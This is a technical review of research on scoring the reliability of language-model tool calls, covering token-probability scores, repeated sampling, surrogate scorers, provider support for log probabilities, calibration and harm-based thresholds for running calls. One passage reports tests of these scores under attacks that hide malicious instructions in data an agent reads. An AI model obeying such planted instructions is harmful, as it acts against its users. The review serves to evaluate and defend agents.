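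In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), wrong arguments were much more common than wrong tools. Qwen3-8B made errors on 6.6% of 35,781 Python requests from the Glaive dataset. Wrong values made up 72% of these errors, unnecessary calls 12%, missing arguments 8% and invented names 7%.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong tool choices separately from other errors. Its simplest token-probability score, the log-probability of the tool name that the model wrote, had AUROCs on BFCL of 0.50 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B. The margin between the two most probable full tool names did better, at 0.84, 0.89 and 0.87, but it requires scoring the name of every available tool. Each model chose the wrong tool only 10 to 19 times, so most of these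 figures are imprecise, but for Gemma 3 4B the two scores' confidence intervals don't overlap.

MetaTool gives a firmer result because it offers ten similar tools per request and the models chose wrongly on about a quarter of 995 requests. The prompt ended where the tool name begins, so the margin between the candidates' first tokens measured the choice of tool directly. The table shows the effect of holding back the 30% of calls with the smallest margin.

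| Model | AUROC of the margin | Wrong tool, all calls run | Wrong tool, 30% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 | 28.5% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.76 | 28.3% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 25.3% | 13.0% |

Part of this signal reflects how confusing the tools are, which can be measured without running the model. Wu and colleagues also used a small text encoder to compare each request with the tool descriptions. The difference in similarity between the two closest descriptions predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74, better than the first-token margin for Gemma 3 4B and slightly worse than it for Qwen 3 4B. On BFCL itself, the first-token margin had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.62, because the models' replies rarely began with the tool name.

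*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used repeated sampling to measure agreement on tools and on arguments separately. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 tasks ten times each, and most tasks needed several calls. When the sequence of tools was similar across attempts, 90% of attempts succeeded, compared with 61% when it varied more. Agreement on arguments had almost no relationship with success (a correlation of 0.12, not significant).

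Many of the differences were in search queries, date formats or message wording, so this doesn't show that disagreement about the recipient of a transfer is harmless. Under the rubric, an attempt also failed if it left out a required tool, which links tool agreement to success almost by definition.

### Calls that no tool can serve

A later test with larger models only partly supports Ye and colleagues' clearest result, that G-NLL did best on sets with Irrelevance. In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 configurations of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, eight of which reasoned before answering. They counted a call as unwarranted if none of the available tools fitted the request, and set each score's threshold to block about 5% of the calls that did need a tool.

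| Score | Unwarranted calls stopped | Needed calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 41% | 7.5% |
| True/false self-check | 39% | 5.6% |
| Share of samples without a call | 27% | 2.6% |
| Mean log-probability of the answer | 25% | 6.8% |
| G-NLL | 23% | 5.8% |
| Semantic entropy, AST matching | 21% | 3.7% |

G-NLL and semantic entropy perform similarly here, though semantic entropy blocked fewer needed calls. Entropy leads partly because it blocked more needed calls. When its threshold was set to block exactly 5% of them, it stopped 35% of unwarranted calls. The self-check, which did badly in Ye and colleagues' test, is nearly as good as entropy here.

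Differences in whether the measures covered the reasoning text may explain much of the disagreement. Malagnino and colleagues computed entropy over the reasoning text whenever there was any, but G-NLL only over the answer. The mean log-probability, also computed only over the answer, did about as badly as G-NLL. The reasoning text therefore seems to contain useful evidence about whether to call a tool, even though much of its uncertainty is about wording. The two studies also count errors differently. Ye and colleagues count a necessary call with a wrong amount as an error, while Malagnino and colleagues count it as a call that should go through.

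In both studies, most scores leave many unwarranted calls undetected. A model can have high confidence in a tool call even when none of the tools fits the request. T-Lens also uses the model's internal state to estimate whether the available tools apply. Combining this estimate with uncertainty stopped 52% of unwarranted calls while blocking 5% of needed ones. An application without access to internal states could check the fit separately, for example by asking a second model whether any tool can serve the request.

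### Longer tasks, larger models and reasoning

BFCL's tasks in this comparison are single-turn, so a call never depends on the result of an earlier one. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, scored individual steps of longer tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant with tools for office work, banking, travel and Slack messages. They compared mean token entropy with self-consistency over four outputs. Without an attack, the AUROCs were:

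| Model | Mean token entropy | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Bhandari and Lingthep repeated the test under three kinds of attack, including malicious instructions hidden in the data that the agent reads. Entropy beat self-consistency in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and condition, all except GLM under one of the attacks. This agrees with the BFCL result, but self-consistency was measured from only four outputs, one greedy and three sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves few chances for disagreement. They also did not test whether the difference between the two scores was significant.

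There is less evidence on larger models. Yeats and colleagues tested perplexity, which ranks calls in the same order as mean NLL, on 750 BFCL requests per model. Its average AUROC was 0.62 for models of about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for models of 70 billion. Token probabilities may work better in larger models, but AUROCs varied widely between models. The variation was greatest among the smaller models, where the spread was 0.22.

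The figure of 0.62 is also lower than the 0.74 to 0.76 that Ye and colleagues measured for mean NLL on Simple and Multiple. A likely reason is that a fifth of the requests in the later test used Java or JavaScript, which Ye and colleagues left out. Qwen3-8B made about 70% of its errors on these requests. A published AUROC may not carry over to a different application, so developers should measure it on their own tools and call format.

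Turning on a model's reasoning mode could weaken both routes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on, which makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. A higher log-probability for the answer could predict a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with it on. These benchmarks did not test tool calls, but a developer who turns on reasoning should check that a high score still indicates a risky call.

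Ye and colleagues also tested only some ways of using samples, namely self-consistency, the self-check and scores based on entropy. They did not test methods that measure how similar samples are, or hybrids such as CoCoA that combine similarity with the probability of the text. A hybrid might suit tool calls because token probabilities can distinguish between calls whose samples all agree, and disagreement between samples identifies some of the riskiest calls.

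## Scoring calls when the provider hides token probabilities

G-NLL did well on open models, which return a probability for every token they generate. But many agents use commercial models through an application programming interface (API), and most of the newest ones return only text.

### Which providers return token probabilities

The table shows what the main providers offered in the second half of 2026. Each entry gives the date of the documentation or forum post it is based on.

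| Models | Probabilities for text | Probabilities for tool calls | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | No | 22–25 November |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | On request, with reasoning off | No field for them in the Responses API | 25 November (text), 10 September (tool calls) |
| Google Gemini 3.X | No | No | 26 August |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Not stated | 26 August |
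| Anthropic Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible API | No | No | 23 October |

Whether OpenAI's models can return token probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out log probabilities, temperature and top-p unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none", and according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, neither do GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's most capable models therefore return no token probabilities. OpenAI also hides their reasoning text, so developers can't score that either.

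The smaller models can run with reasoning off, but this doesn't make token probabilities available for their tool calls. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for the Responses API, lists log probabilities as a field of text output. A tool call is a separate item with a name, arguments and a status, but no field for log probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can also call tools through an older API, Chat Completions, if reasoning is off, but a developer would have to test whether the log probabilities returned there include the tokens of the call.

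One workaround is to describe the tools in the prompt and have the model write its call as ordinary text. This is also worth testing, because developers reported problems with earlier models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting an empty list of log probabilities whenever a JSON schema constrained the text, even with reasoning off. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the written token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. The written token's probability is enough to compute G-NLL, but not entropy or the margin.

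Google announced token probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*) but has since withdrawn them from its 3.X models. A year after the announcement, the developer J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why these models no longer returned them when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply on Google's forum was that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. According to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the API began to reject such requests. An agent that relies on token probabilities therefore needs a fallback, because the provider can remove them from a model already in use.

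Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an API that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The API ignores requests for log probabilities without returning an error, so the software has to check whether the reply includes them. It also returns only one reply per request, so ten samples take ten requests, and it caps the temperature at 1.

### When repeated samples are nearly identical

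Repeated sampling is the obvious substitute for token probabilities, but it fails when a model writes the same call almost every time. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao and colleagues drew five samples per request from the xLAM dataset at a temperature of 0.8. They tested whether agreement among the samples predicted the correctness of the call written at temperature 0.

For two sizes of one commercial model, 94% to 96% of the resampled calls were identical, and self-consistency had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. For two sizes of an open-weight model whose calls varied more, its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81. Across five models, the AUROC was lower for models whose samples agreed more, and the relationship was nearly linear (a correlation of −0.96).

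A short calculation shows why. Suppose that 95% of requests have unanimous samples and that 20% of calls are wrong. In the best case, every disagreement falls on a wrong call. Then a quarter of the wrong calls stand out, and the other three-quarters tie with all the correct ones:

AUROC = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

A higher temperature might separate some of the ties. The 0.8 setting probably hid some variation, since Ye and colleagues found that sampling worked better at 1 or 1.5 than at 0.5. But developers using commercial models often can't raise the temperature that far. OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting, and Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible API caps it at 1.

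Zhao and colleagues don't name the models, so a developer can't look up whether a particular model is in the repetitive group. The developer can test it by resampling a few hundred typical requests and counting how many produce more than one distinct call. If nearly every request produces the same call each time, disagreement between samples can catch only a small share of the errors, unless errors are rare.

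### How a surrogate scorer works

Zhao and colleagues' alternative is a surrogate scorer, a second model with readable token probabilities that scores the first model's call. They mainly used Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, all open models that a developer can run on their own hardware. The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent's model writes a call, and the application intercepts it before it runs.
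2. The application gives the surrogate the same conversation and tool descriptions, followed by the proposed call.
3. The surrogate processes this text in one pass and returns the probability that it would have given to each token of the call. It doesn't write a call of its own.
4. The application turns these probabilities into one or more scores, which Zhao and colleagues call readouts.
5. The application runs the call or holds it back.

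The surrogate's probabilities don't estimate the hidden ones. Given the same conversation, the agent's model may have assigned "Maria Lopez" a probability near 1, while the surrogate assigns a higher probability to Rossi. This disagreement is useful because it can reveal an error that the agent's model would repeat in every sample.

The first of the four readouts, value likelihood, is the log probability of the tokens in the argument values, such as the recipient and the amount. Zhao and colleagues call it teacher forcing, the usual term for making a model process a given text instead of writing its own.

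The second subtracts the same value's log probability when the surrogate can't see the customer's request:

PMI(value) = ln p(value | request, tools) − ln p(value | tools)

Here, pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the request supports the value. The subtraction corrects for values that are likely whatever the customer asks for. In this invented example, one customer asked to send 41.37 euros and another gave no amount, but the tool description contains 50 as a sample value.

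| Value in the call | Probability with the request | Probability without it | Log-likelihood | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `amount=41.37`, as requested | 0.40 | 0.0001 | −0.92 | 8.29 |
| `amount=50`, made up | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0 |

Likelihood alone ranks the made-up amount as safer, while PMI reverses the order. But a correct default such as `currency="EUR"` can also have a PMI near zero, so PMI suits values that should come from the request.

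The third readout is a verdict. The application asks the surrogate whether the call is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

verdict = p(YES) / [p(YES) + p(NO)]

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the verdict is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. How well the verdict separates correct calls from wrong ones can depend on how the application obtains these probabilities. On xLAM, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.72 when Zhao and colleagues read the probabilities from the surrogate's next-token distribution, but was near chance when they inserted each answer in turn and scored it.

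The fourth readout, tool competition, tests whether the surrogate ranks the chosen tool above similar available tools. In the banking example, it would compare `send_money` with `request_money`.

The verdict works for any action, including a whole program. Value likelihood and PMI work only when the action is a single tool call with separate arguments and the software returns probabilities for prompt tokens as well as generated ones.

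### Which readout detects which error

Zhao and colleagues expected the verdict to work best for judging a whole action, the two likelihood readouts for finding wrong values, and tool competition for finding wrong tools. The table shows AUROCs with Qwen3-32B as the surrogate. The combined score averages a call's rank on the verdict and its rank on value likelihood. Stated confidence is the number the agent's own model gave when asked how sure it was. A dash means there is no figure for that combination.

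| Test set | Main source of error | Verdict | Value likelihood | PMI | Combined | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Whole action | 0.89 | – | – | – | 0.79 |
| BFCL, base | Whole action | 0.73 | 0.63 | – | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| BFCL, long context | Whole action | 0.72 | 0.64 | – | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| BFCL v3, short calls | Argument values | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| BFCL, parallel | Argument values | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
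| NESTFUL | Argument values | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BFCL, missing argument | Argument values | 0.52 | 0.57 | – | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| BFCL, missing function | Choice of tool | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.62 |
| xLAM | Few errors of any kind | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | – | 0.71 |

In AppWorld, where an agent writes code that operates simulated apps, the verdict is clearly better than stated confidence. The evidence for value likelihood is clearest in NESTFUL, where calls use the results of earlier calls. Zhao and colleagues also compared the scores with the share of argument values that each call got right. The correlation was up to 0.41 for value likelihood but 0.02 for the verdict, so the verdict is apparently of little use for identifying calls that contain a wrong value.

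When the available tools don't include the function the agent needs, tool competition reaches 0.681, compared with 0.592 for the verdict and 0.624 for stated confidence. One would hope for this result, because the agent is likely to pick the nearest substitute. Zhao and colleagues give no significance test for the difference.

The evidence for the rest of the pattern is weaker. On the short BFCL calls, the verdict ties with PMI even though most errors are in values. On the parallel calls, all three readouts are within 0.01 of each other, and on NESTFUL, PMI is the worst. A developer could reasonably use value likelihood for calls with risky arguments, but should first compare the readouts on labelled calls.

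Missing arguments are hard to detect with any readout. The verdict performs close to chance, and value likelihood is only slightly better, perhaps because an invented value often looks ordinary. Averaging their ranks reaches about 0.62. A trained combination reached 0.70, but only the 565 calls that had arguments were included, so the test was slightly different.

The surrogate size needed also depends on the readout. Replacing the 32B model with Qwen3-14B changed the AUROC of value likelihood by less than 0.015 in all six comparisons. The verdict's AUROC was significantly lower with the smaller model in six of nine comparisons, and it fell from 0.63 to 0.51 on the missing-function set. PMI's AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.05 in the two comparisons available. Zhao and colleagues did not test surrogates with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

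These AUROCs give moderate gains. When the application held back the half of calls with the lowest confidence, the accuracy of the rest rose from 69% to 74% on BFCL and from 37% to 52% on a difficult subset of xLAM. Planted errors are a poor guide to how well a surrogate will do in use, because they are easier to detect. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted one call in each xLAM sequence, the AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.71 for errors that the agent's model made itself.

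### When a high likelihood is a bad sign

A wrong call is sometimes more probable than the right one because it is more ordinary. In the example above, the surrogate gave the made-up 50 euros a higher probability than the unusual but correct 41.37. A likelihood readout normally scores more probable calls as safer. If most of an agent's errors are of this kind, wrong calls tend to have higher likelihoods than right ones, and the AUROC of value likelihood falls below 0.5.

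Reversing a readout's score, so that low likelihood counts as evidence that a call is correct, turns an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60. But the developer needs labelled calls to know whether to reverse it. If the score points in the wrong direction, the application would mostly hold back correct calls and run wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose each readout's direction on one part of the labelled data and tested it on another. They warn against carrying that choice over from one kind of task to another.

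The number of labelled calls matters when choosing the sign of a weak readout. Value likelihood had an AUROC of 0.55 on the short BFCL calls. With 200 labelled calls, 20 of them wrong, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.07, so a developer would choose the wrong sign about one time in four. Dropping such a weak readout is safer than guessing its sign. The method is described as training-free, but this applies only to the surrogate, since choosing the sign requires labelled examples.

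Once the sign of each readout is known, averaging ranks across the readouts reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one. The application ranks the calls by each readout, reverses the ranking where necessary and averages the ranks. On six sets of tasks, this average was never more than 0.02 below the best score. Always using the verdict fell up to 0.18 below it, and always using value likelihood up to 0.17. A trained combination did no better than the average in a test on 216 calls.

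### Compared with asking the agent how sure it is

Asking the agent's own model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 is simpler than running a second model and often works about as well.

Zhao and colleagues first tested whether reading probabilities works better than asking for a number. They had Qwen3-32B judge the same actions twice, once by stating a confidence and once through the probability of YES. The probability's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 higher on five of six datasets and 0.02 higher on the sixth, which had calls with a missing argument. Both methods used the same model, so model ability can't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that a model expresses its uncertainty too coarsely when it has to write a number.

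The surrogate has a smaller advantage over a stronger model's stated confidence. Across five datasets with 2,439 actions, the verdict's AUROC was on average only 0.022 higher (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.043). That comparison excluded the missing-argument set, where the verdict is close to chance.

The results behind the average vary widely between models and tasks. On xLAM, PMI beat the stated confidence of all three models outside the commercial family, by 0.28 and 0.26 for the two whose stated confidence was near chance and by 0.07 for the third, which judged itself better. On BFCL, the verdict only tied with the same three models. For example, one had an AUROC of 0.74 with either method on the base set. On AppWorld, the verdict beat one of the two commercial models but tied with the other, at 0.92 against 0.91. There was also a tie on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, at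 0.73 against 0.72.

The verdict had its largest lead over stated confidence on hard programming problems. Its AUROC on 139 solutions was 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the confidence stated by the commercial model that wrote them. Zhao and colleagues used a large open model as the scorer in this test instead of the 32B one, so the result doesn't show how well a smaller surrogate would do. The solutions were also whole programs rather than tool calls.

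A developer should therefore measure stated confidence first, because a surrogate may add little if stated confidence already separates right calls from wrong ones. A surrogate is more likely to be worthwhile if the agent's model is confident in most of its mistakes.

### Returning the score to the agent

An application can also show the score to the agent. Zhao and colleagues tested this with one of the commercial models on multi-step tasks. After each step, the application returned the tool's result with the surrogate's combined score, and the model decided what to do next. Because the score arrived after the action had run, it could help the model repair a mistake but not prevent one.

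An agent may become more careful when it sees any number, even a meaningless one. To test this, Zhao and colleagues included a control in which the application returned a random number between 0 and 1. They ran the experiment on 193 tasks from NL2BASH, where the agent writes shell commands, and on 417 difficult tasks from AppWorld.

| Shown after each step | NL2BASH tasks solved | AppWorld tasks solved |
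|---|---|---|
| Result only | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Notice of an audit, without a number | 38.9% | – |
| Random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| Verdict | 43.0% | – |
| PMI | 47.2% | – |
| Value likelihood | 49.7% | – |
| Combined score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

On the shell tasks, the combined score beat the random score by 7.8 percentage points (p = 0.003). The agent solved 19 tasks only with the combined score and 4 only with the random one. On AppWorld, the two scores helped about equally, with 46 tasks solved only with one and 44 only with the other. AppWorld would have looked like the stronger result if the combined score had not been compared with a random one.

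This is probably because the two environments report errors differently. A faulty AppWorld program usually stops with an error message, which gives the agent more information than a score could. A faulty shell command often returns a plausible but wrong file count or list. Among 1,176 steps from the benchmark's published reference runs, half of the wrong ones produced no error text. The scores were also worse at predicting whether the agent would complete the task on AppWorld (AUROC 0.39 to 0.47) than on the shell tasks (0.64).

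The random control is imperfect because its scores differed from the real ones in more than accuracy. The real scores stayed in a fairly narrow band around 0.64, whereas the random ones had twice the spread and were sometimes close to 0. A related experiment avoided this problem by using the same scores in both conditions. The model reviewed its finished calls with the surrogate's scores next to them, and the control assigned those scores to different calls. On xLAM, correctly matched scores led to better corrections than mismatched ones for both commercial models (p = 0.013 and 0.006). On NESTFUL and a newer version of BFCL, where the model could recompute a result or reread the tool's output, reviewing with the scores was no better than reviewing without them.

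For a bank transfer, it is still safer to use the score to hold back a doubtful call before it runs. Feedback suits actions that the agent can undo or repeat, especially when the tool's output doesn't show that something went wrong.

### Errors outside the surrogate's view

The surrogate's score, like the others, can't catch a needed call that the agent leaves out. Zhao and colleagues excluded τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, from their results on single calls, partly because most failures on it are omissions. An application could have the surrogate score every reply as well as every call, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

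The surrogate also reads the same conversation as the agent and has no other source of facts. Suppose Maria closed her account last week and the saved contact is out of date. The transfer matches the request, the tool description and the contact list, so every readout could indicate that the call is correct. Scoring can't replace a lookup in the bank's records, which would find the problem.

Zhao and colleagues tested only two commercial models, both from the same unnamed family. A developer using a different provider therefore has no published figure to rely on, and has to label a sample of the agent's own calls to learn whether the surrogate ranks them well.

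## Calibrating a score and setting the threshold for running a call

The best score threshold for running a call depends on how much harm a wrong call does compared with the benefit of a right one. A developer can calculate this threshold exactly if the score is a calibrated probability that the call is correct.

### The threshold rule

Subramani and colleagues start from the values of the four possible outcomes:

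| | The call is correct | The call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The application runs it | tp | fp |
| The application holds it back | fn | tn |

If the call is correct with probability p, running it is worth p·tp + (1 − p)·fp on average, and holding it back is worth p·fn + (1 − p)·tn. Running is the better choice when p is above

τ = (tn − fp) / [(tp − fn) + (tn − fp)]

Here tn − fp is the benefit of stopping a wrong call, and tp − fn is the loss from stopping a correct one. When the application holds a call back, nothing happens whether or not the call was correct, so tn and fn are nearly equal. Setting both to 0, giving a correct call a value of 1 and writing h for the harm of a wrong call leaves

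τ = h / (1 + h)

Subramani and colleagues set the harm at 1/9, 1 and 9 for low, medium and high risk. The table matches these levels with actions by the banking assistant.

| Harm of a wrong call | Example | Threshold | Average value of running a call with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | Reading out the wrong balance | 0.1 | +0.78 |
| 1 | Requesting 15 euros from the wrong friend | 0.5 | +0.60 |
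| 9 | Sending 40 euros to the wrong Maria | 0.9 | −1.00 |

The same call is worth running in the first two cases but not in the third. A harm of 9 is modest. If erasing a customer's files is 999 times as bad as a correct call is good, the threshold is 0.999. No score on BFCL comes close to that reliability, since about 7% of even the most certain Parallel-Multiple replies were wrong. An application should ask for confirmation before every such call.

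The harm also depends on the call's arguments, so a bank might set a higher threshold for larger transfers. Subramani and colleagues note that a more careful version would give a value to each pair of intended and chosen actions. They also note that fn may be slightly higher than tn, because a good clarifying question is easier to ask when the held-back call was right. That would raise the threshold a little.

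An agent that can also answer without a tool needs a separate threshold for deciding whether to call one. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, an agent's confidence that a call is warranted can be too high while its confidence in its final answer is too low, or the reverse. An unnecessary call is wasted, whereas answering without a needed tool can give the user an invented answer.

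### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

Calibration errors matter when they put a call on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose a score gives some transfers a confidence of 0.92, but only 75% of them are correct. With a harm of 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the application runs them and loses 1.5 units per call on average. With a harm of 1, the same error doesn't change the decision, because 0.92 and 0.75 are both above the threshold of 0.5.

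A developer could avoid probabilities by trying different cut-offs on labelled calls and keeping the one with the highest total value. This works for one level of harm, but the developer has to repeat it for every other level. With calibrated probabilities, the application can use a threshold of 0.1 for balance lookups and 0.97 for large transfers without new tuning.

### How raw scores err

Some scores convert directly into probabilities. G-NLL gives the probability of the whole text, the maximum NLL gives the probability of the least likely token, and the mean NLL gives a typical token probability. Ye and colleagues compared these probabilities with the observed accuracy on the four answerable BFCL tasks, using the smooth version of calibration error.

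The typical token probability was the worst calibrated score and was far too high. Tokens in calls had an average probability of 0.97, but fewer than 90% of the replies were correct.

The whole-text probability given by G-NLL was too low, with a calibration error of 0.147. Scoring only the semantically meaningful tokens reduced the error to 0.091, because the other tokens lower the probability but have no bearing on correctness. The probability of the least likely token was the best calibrated, with an error of 0.075 across all tokens and 0.053 across meaningful ones. It was still slightly too low, but less so than the whole-text probability, which can never exceed it. Scoring only meaningful tokens improved the calibration of the whole-text probability on nine of the ten sets of tasks, and that of the least likely token on six.

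This doesn't make the least likely token the best score to use, because G-NLL ranks calls better and its calibration can be repaired.

The direction of the error also depends on the data. On the harder test that Subramani and colleagues used, described below, the models got fewer than half of the calls right, so the product of the token probabilities was often too high, even though multiplying many probabilities lowers the score. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction from a published result.

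### Recalibrating with labelled calls

Post-hoc calibration takes a finished score and learns from labelled calls how to convert it into a probability. Platt scaling does this with a logistic curve. For G-NLL, written u, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a·u)))

and the developer chooses a and b to fit the labels as well as possible. Suppose the fit gives a = 2 and b = 3. Each threshold on p then corresponds to a limit on G-NLL:

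| Harm | Threshold on p | Highest G-NLL that runs | The same limit as a raw text probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 2.60 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Without the correction, an application with a harm of 9 would require a text probability of at least 0.9, or a G-NLL of at most 0.11, and would needlessly hold back every call with a G-NLL between 0.11 and 0.40. On the curve, even a call with a G-NLL of 0 has a probability of only 0.95, so if the harm is above about 20, no call should run automatically.

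Platt scaling keeps the calls in the same order, so it changes where the developer should put the threshold but not which score ranks calls best. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can create ties but can't reverse the order of two calls. Histogram binning gives each call the share of correct calls in its bin, so it can reorder calls if a bin of higher scores has a lower share.

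Some scores need that reordering because no rising curve can calibrate them. In Ye and colleagues' test, accuracy rose to about 0.75 where the true/false self-check gave a confidence of 0.2, fell to 0.63 around 0.5, peaked near 0.90 around 0.8 and then fell again.

Discrete semantic entropy isn't a probability, so a developer has to map it onto one with labelled data. Self-consistency needs this mapping too, because it is 1 whenever all the samples agree, even if they are wrong. After recalibration, all calls with unanimous samples share one probability. If 93% of them are correct, the application runs all of them at a threshold of 0.9 and none at 0.95. If the developer estimates that 93% from 100 labelled calls with unanimous samples, the 95% confidence interval extends about five points in each direction, which is too wide to show that the true figure is above 90%.

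### MICE

MICE (model-internal confidence estimators) combines token probabilities with evidence from the model's earlier layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is decoded into tokens. Subramani and colleagues also decode the earlier layers. They suspected that a call that forms gradually over the later layers is more trustworthy than one that changes abruptly at the end, even if both finish with the same probabilities.

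The method works as follows:

1. The model writes the call y by greedy decoding.
2. At each earlier layer i, the software multiplies the layer's internal state before each token by the matrix that the last layer uses to produce logits, and takes the highest-scoring token: yₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = argmax(hₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ W_out). This gives a draft with as many tokens as the call.
3. A separate language model, DeBERTa, measures how similar each draft is to the final call. The measure, BERTScore, matches up the tokens of the two texts by their meaning in context.
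4. The software multiplies the probabilities of the call's tokens, leaving out fixed formatting, to get a raw confidence.
5. A classifier turns the similarities and the raw confidence into a probability that the call is correct.

When Llama 3 8B was asked for the date one year after 15 October 2022, its drafts at layers 5 and 15 were gibberish. The draft at layer 25 had fragments of the question, and the draft at layer 31 had most of the call. The draft at layer 32, the last layer, was a call to `add_date` with the right start date and 365 days.

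The data came from STE (simulated trial and error), a synthetic dataset of requests for 50 tools. Each request came with eight worked examples. Subramani and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,500 labelled calls, 30 per tool, and used another 750 for the final test. For the classifier, they tried logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the votes of 1,000 decision trees.

The baselines for MICE were the raw confidence and two recalibrated versions of it. One used histogram binning with 25 bins, and the other used kernel regression, which estimates accuracy from a weighted average of training calls with similar confidence.

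To measure the practical value of each estimator, they introduced expected tool-calling utility, the average value per call when the agent follows the threshold rule:

U = (correct calls run − h · wrong calls run) / all calls

An agent that never runs anything scores 0. The last column averages U over thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999, each with its corresponding harm. "New tool" means the classifier had no training calls for the tool it was judging.

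| Model and estimator | Calibration error | U, harm 1 | U, harm 9 | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B:** raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 | 0.001 |
| Histogram binning | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| Kernel regression | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.144 |
| MICE, random forest, new tool | 0.065 | 0.011 | −0.016 | 0.096 |
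| **Llama 3.1 8B:** raw confidence | 0.229 | −0.129 | −0.579 | −0.127 |
| Histogram binning | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Kernel regression | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.104 |
| MICE, random forest, new tool | 0.050 | 0.051 | −0.008 | 0.073 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B:** raw confidence | 0.312 | −0.209 | −1.528 | −0.458 |
| Histogram binning | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
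| Kernel regression | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.095 |
| MICE, random forest, new tool | 0.061 | 0.021 | −0.068 | 0.049 |

Applying the threshold rule to raw confidence is dangerous here. At a harm of 9, an agent based on Llama 3.2 3B would lose the value of one and a half correct calls per request. Recalibration removes the losses, but at that harm it does so by blocking almost every call.

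MICE is no better calibrated than the two simpler corrections, but it separates right calls from wrong ones more sharply, which leaves some calls safe enough to run. With the random forest, the gain in utility was statistically significant for all three models at a harm of 1, and for the two 8B models at a harm of 9. At a harm of 1/9, the gain was not significant because running nearly every call is already close to optimal.

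The gains are small in absolute terms. At a harm of 1/9, several estimators for Llama 3 8B score 0.356, the same score an agent would get by running every call if 42% of the calls were correct. A perfect judge would therefore score 0.42 at any level of harm. MICE scores about a quarter of that at a harm of 1. At a harm of 9, it scores 0.024, which over 750 requests equals the value of 18 correct calls.

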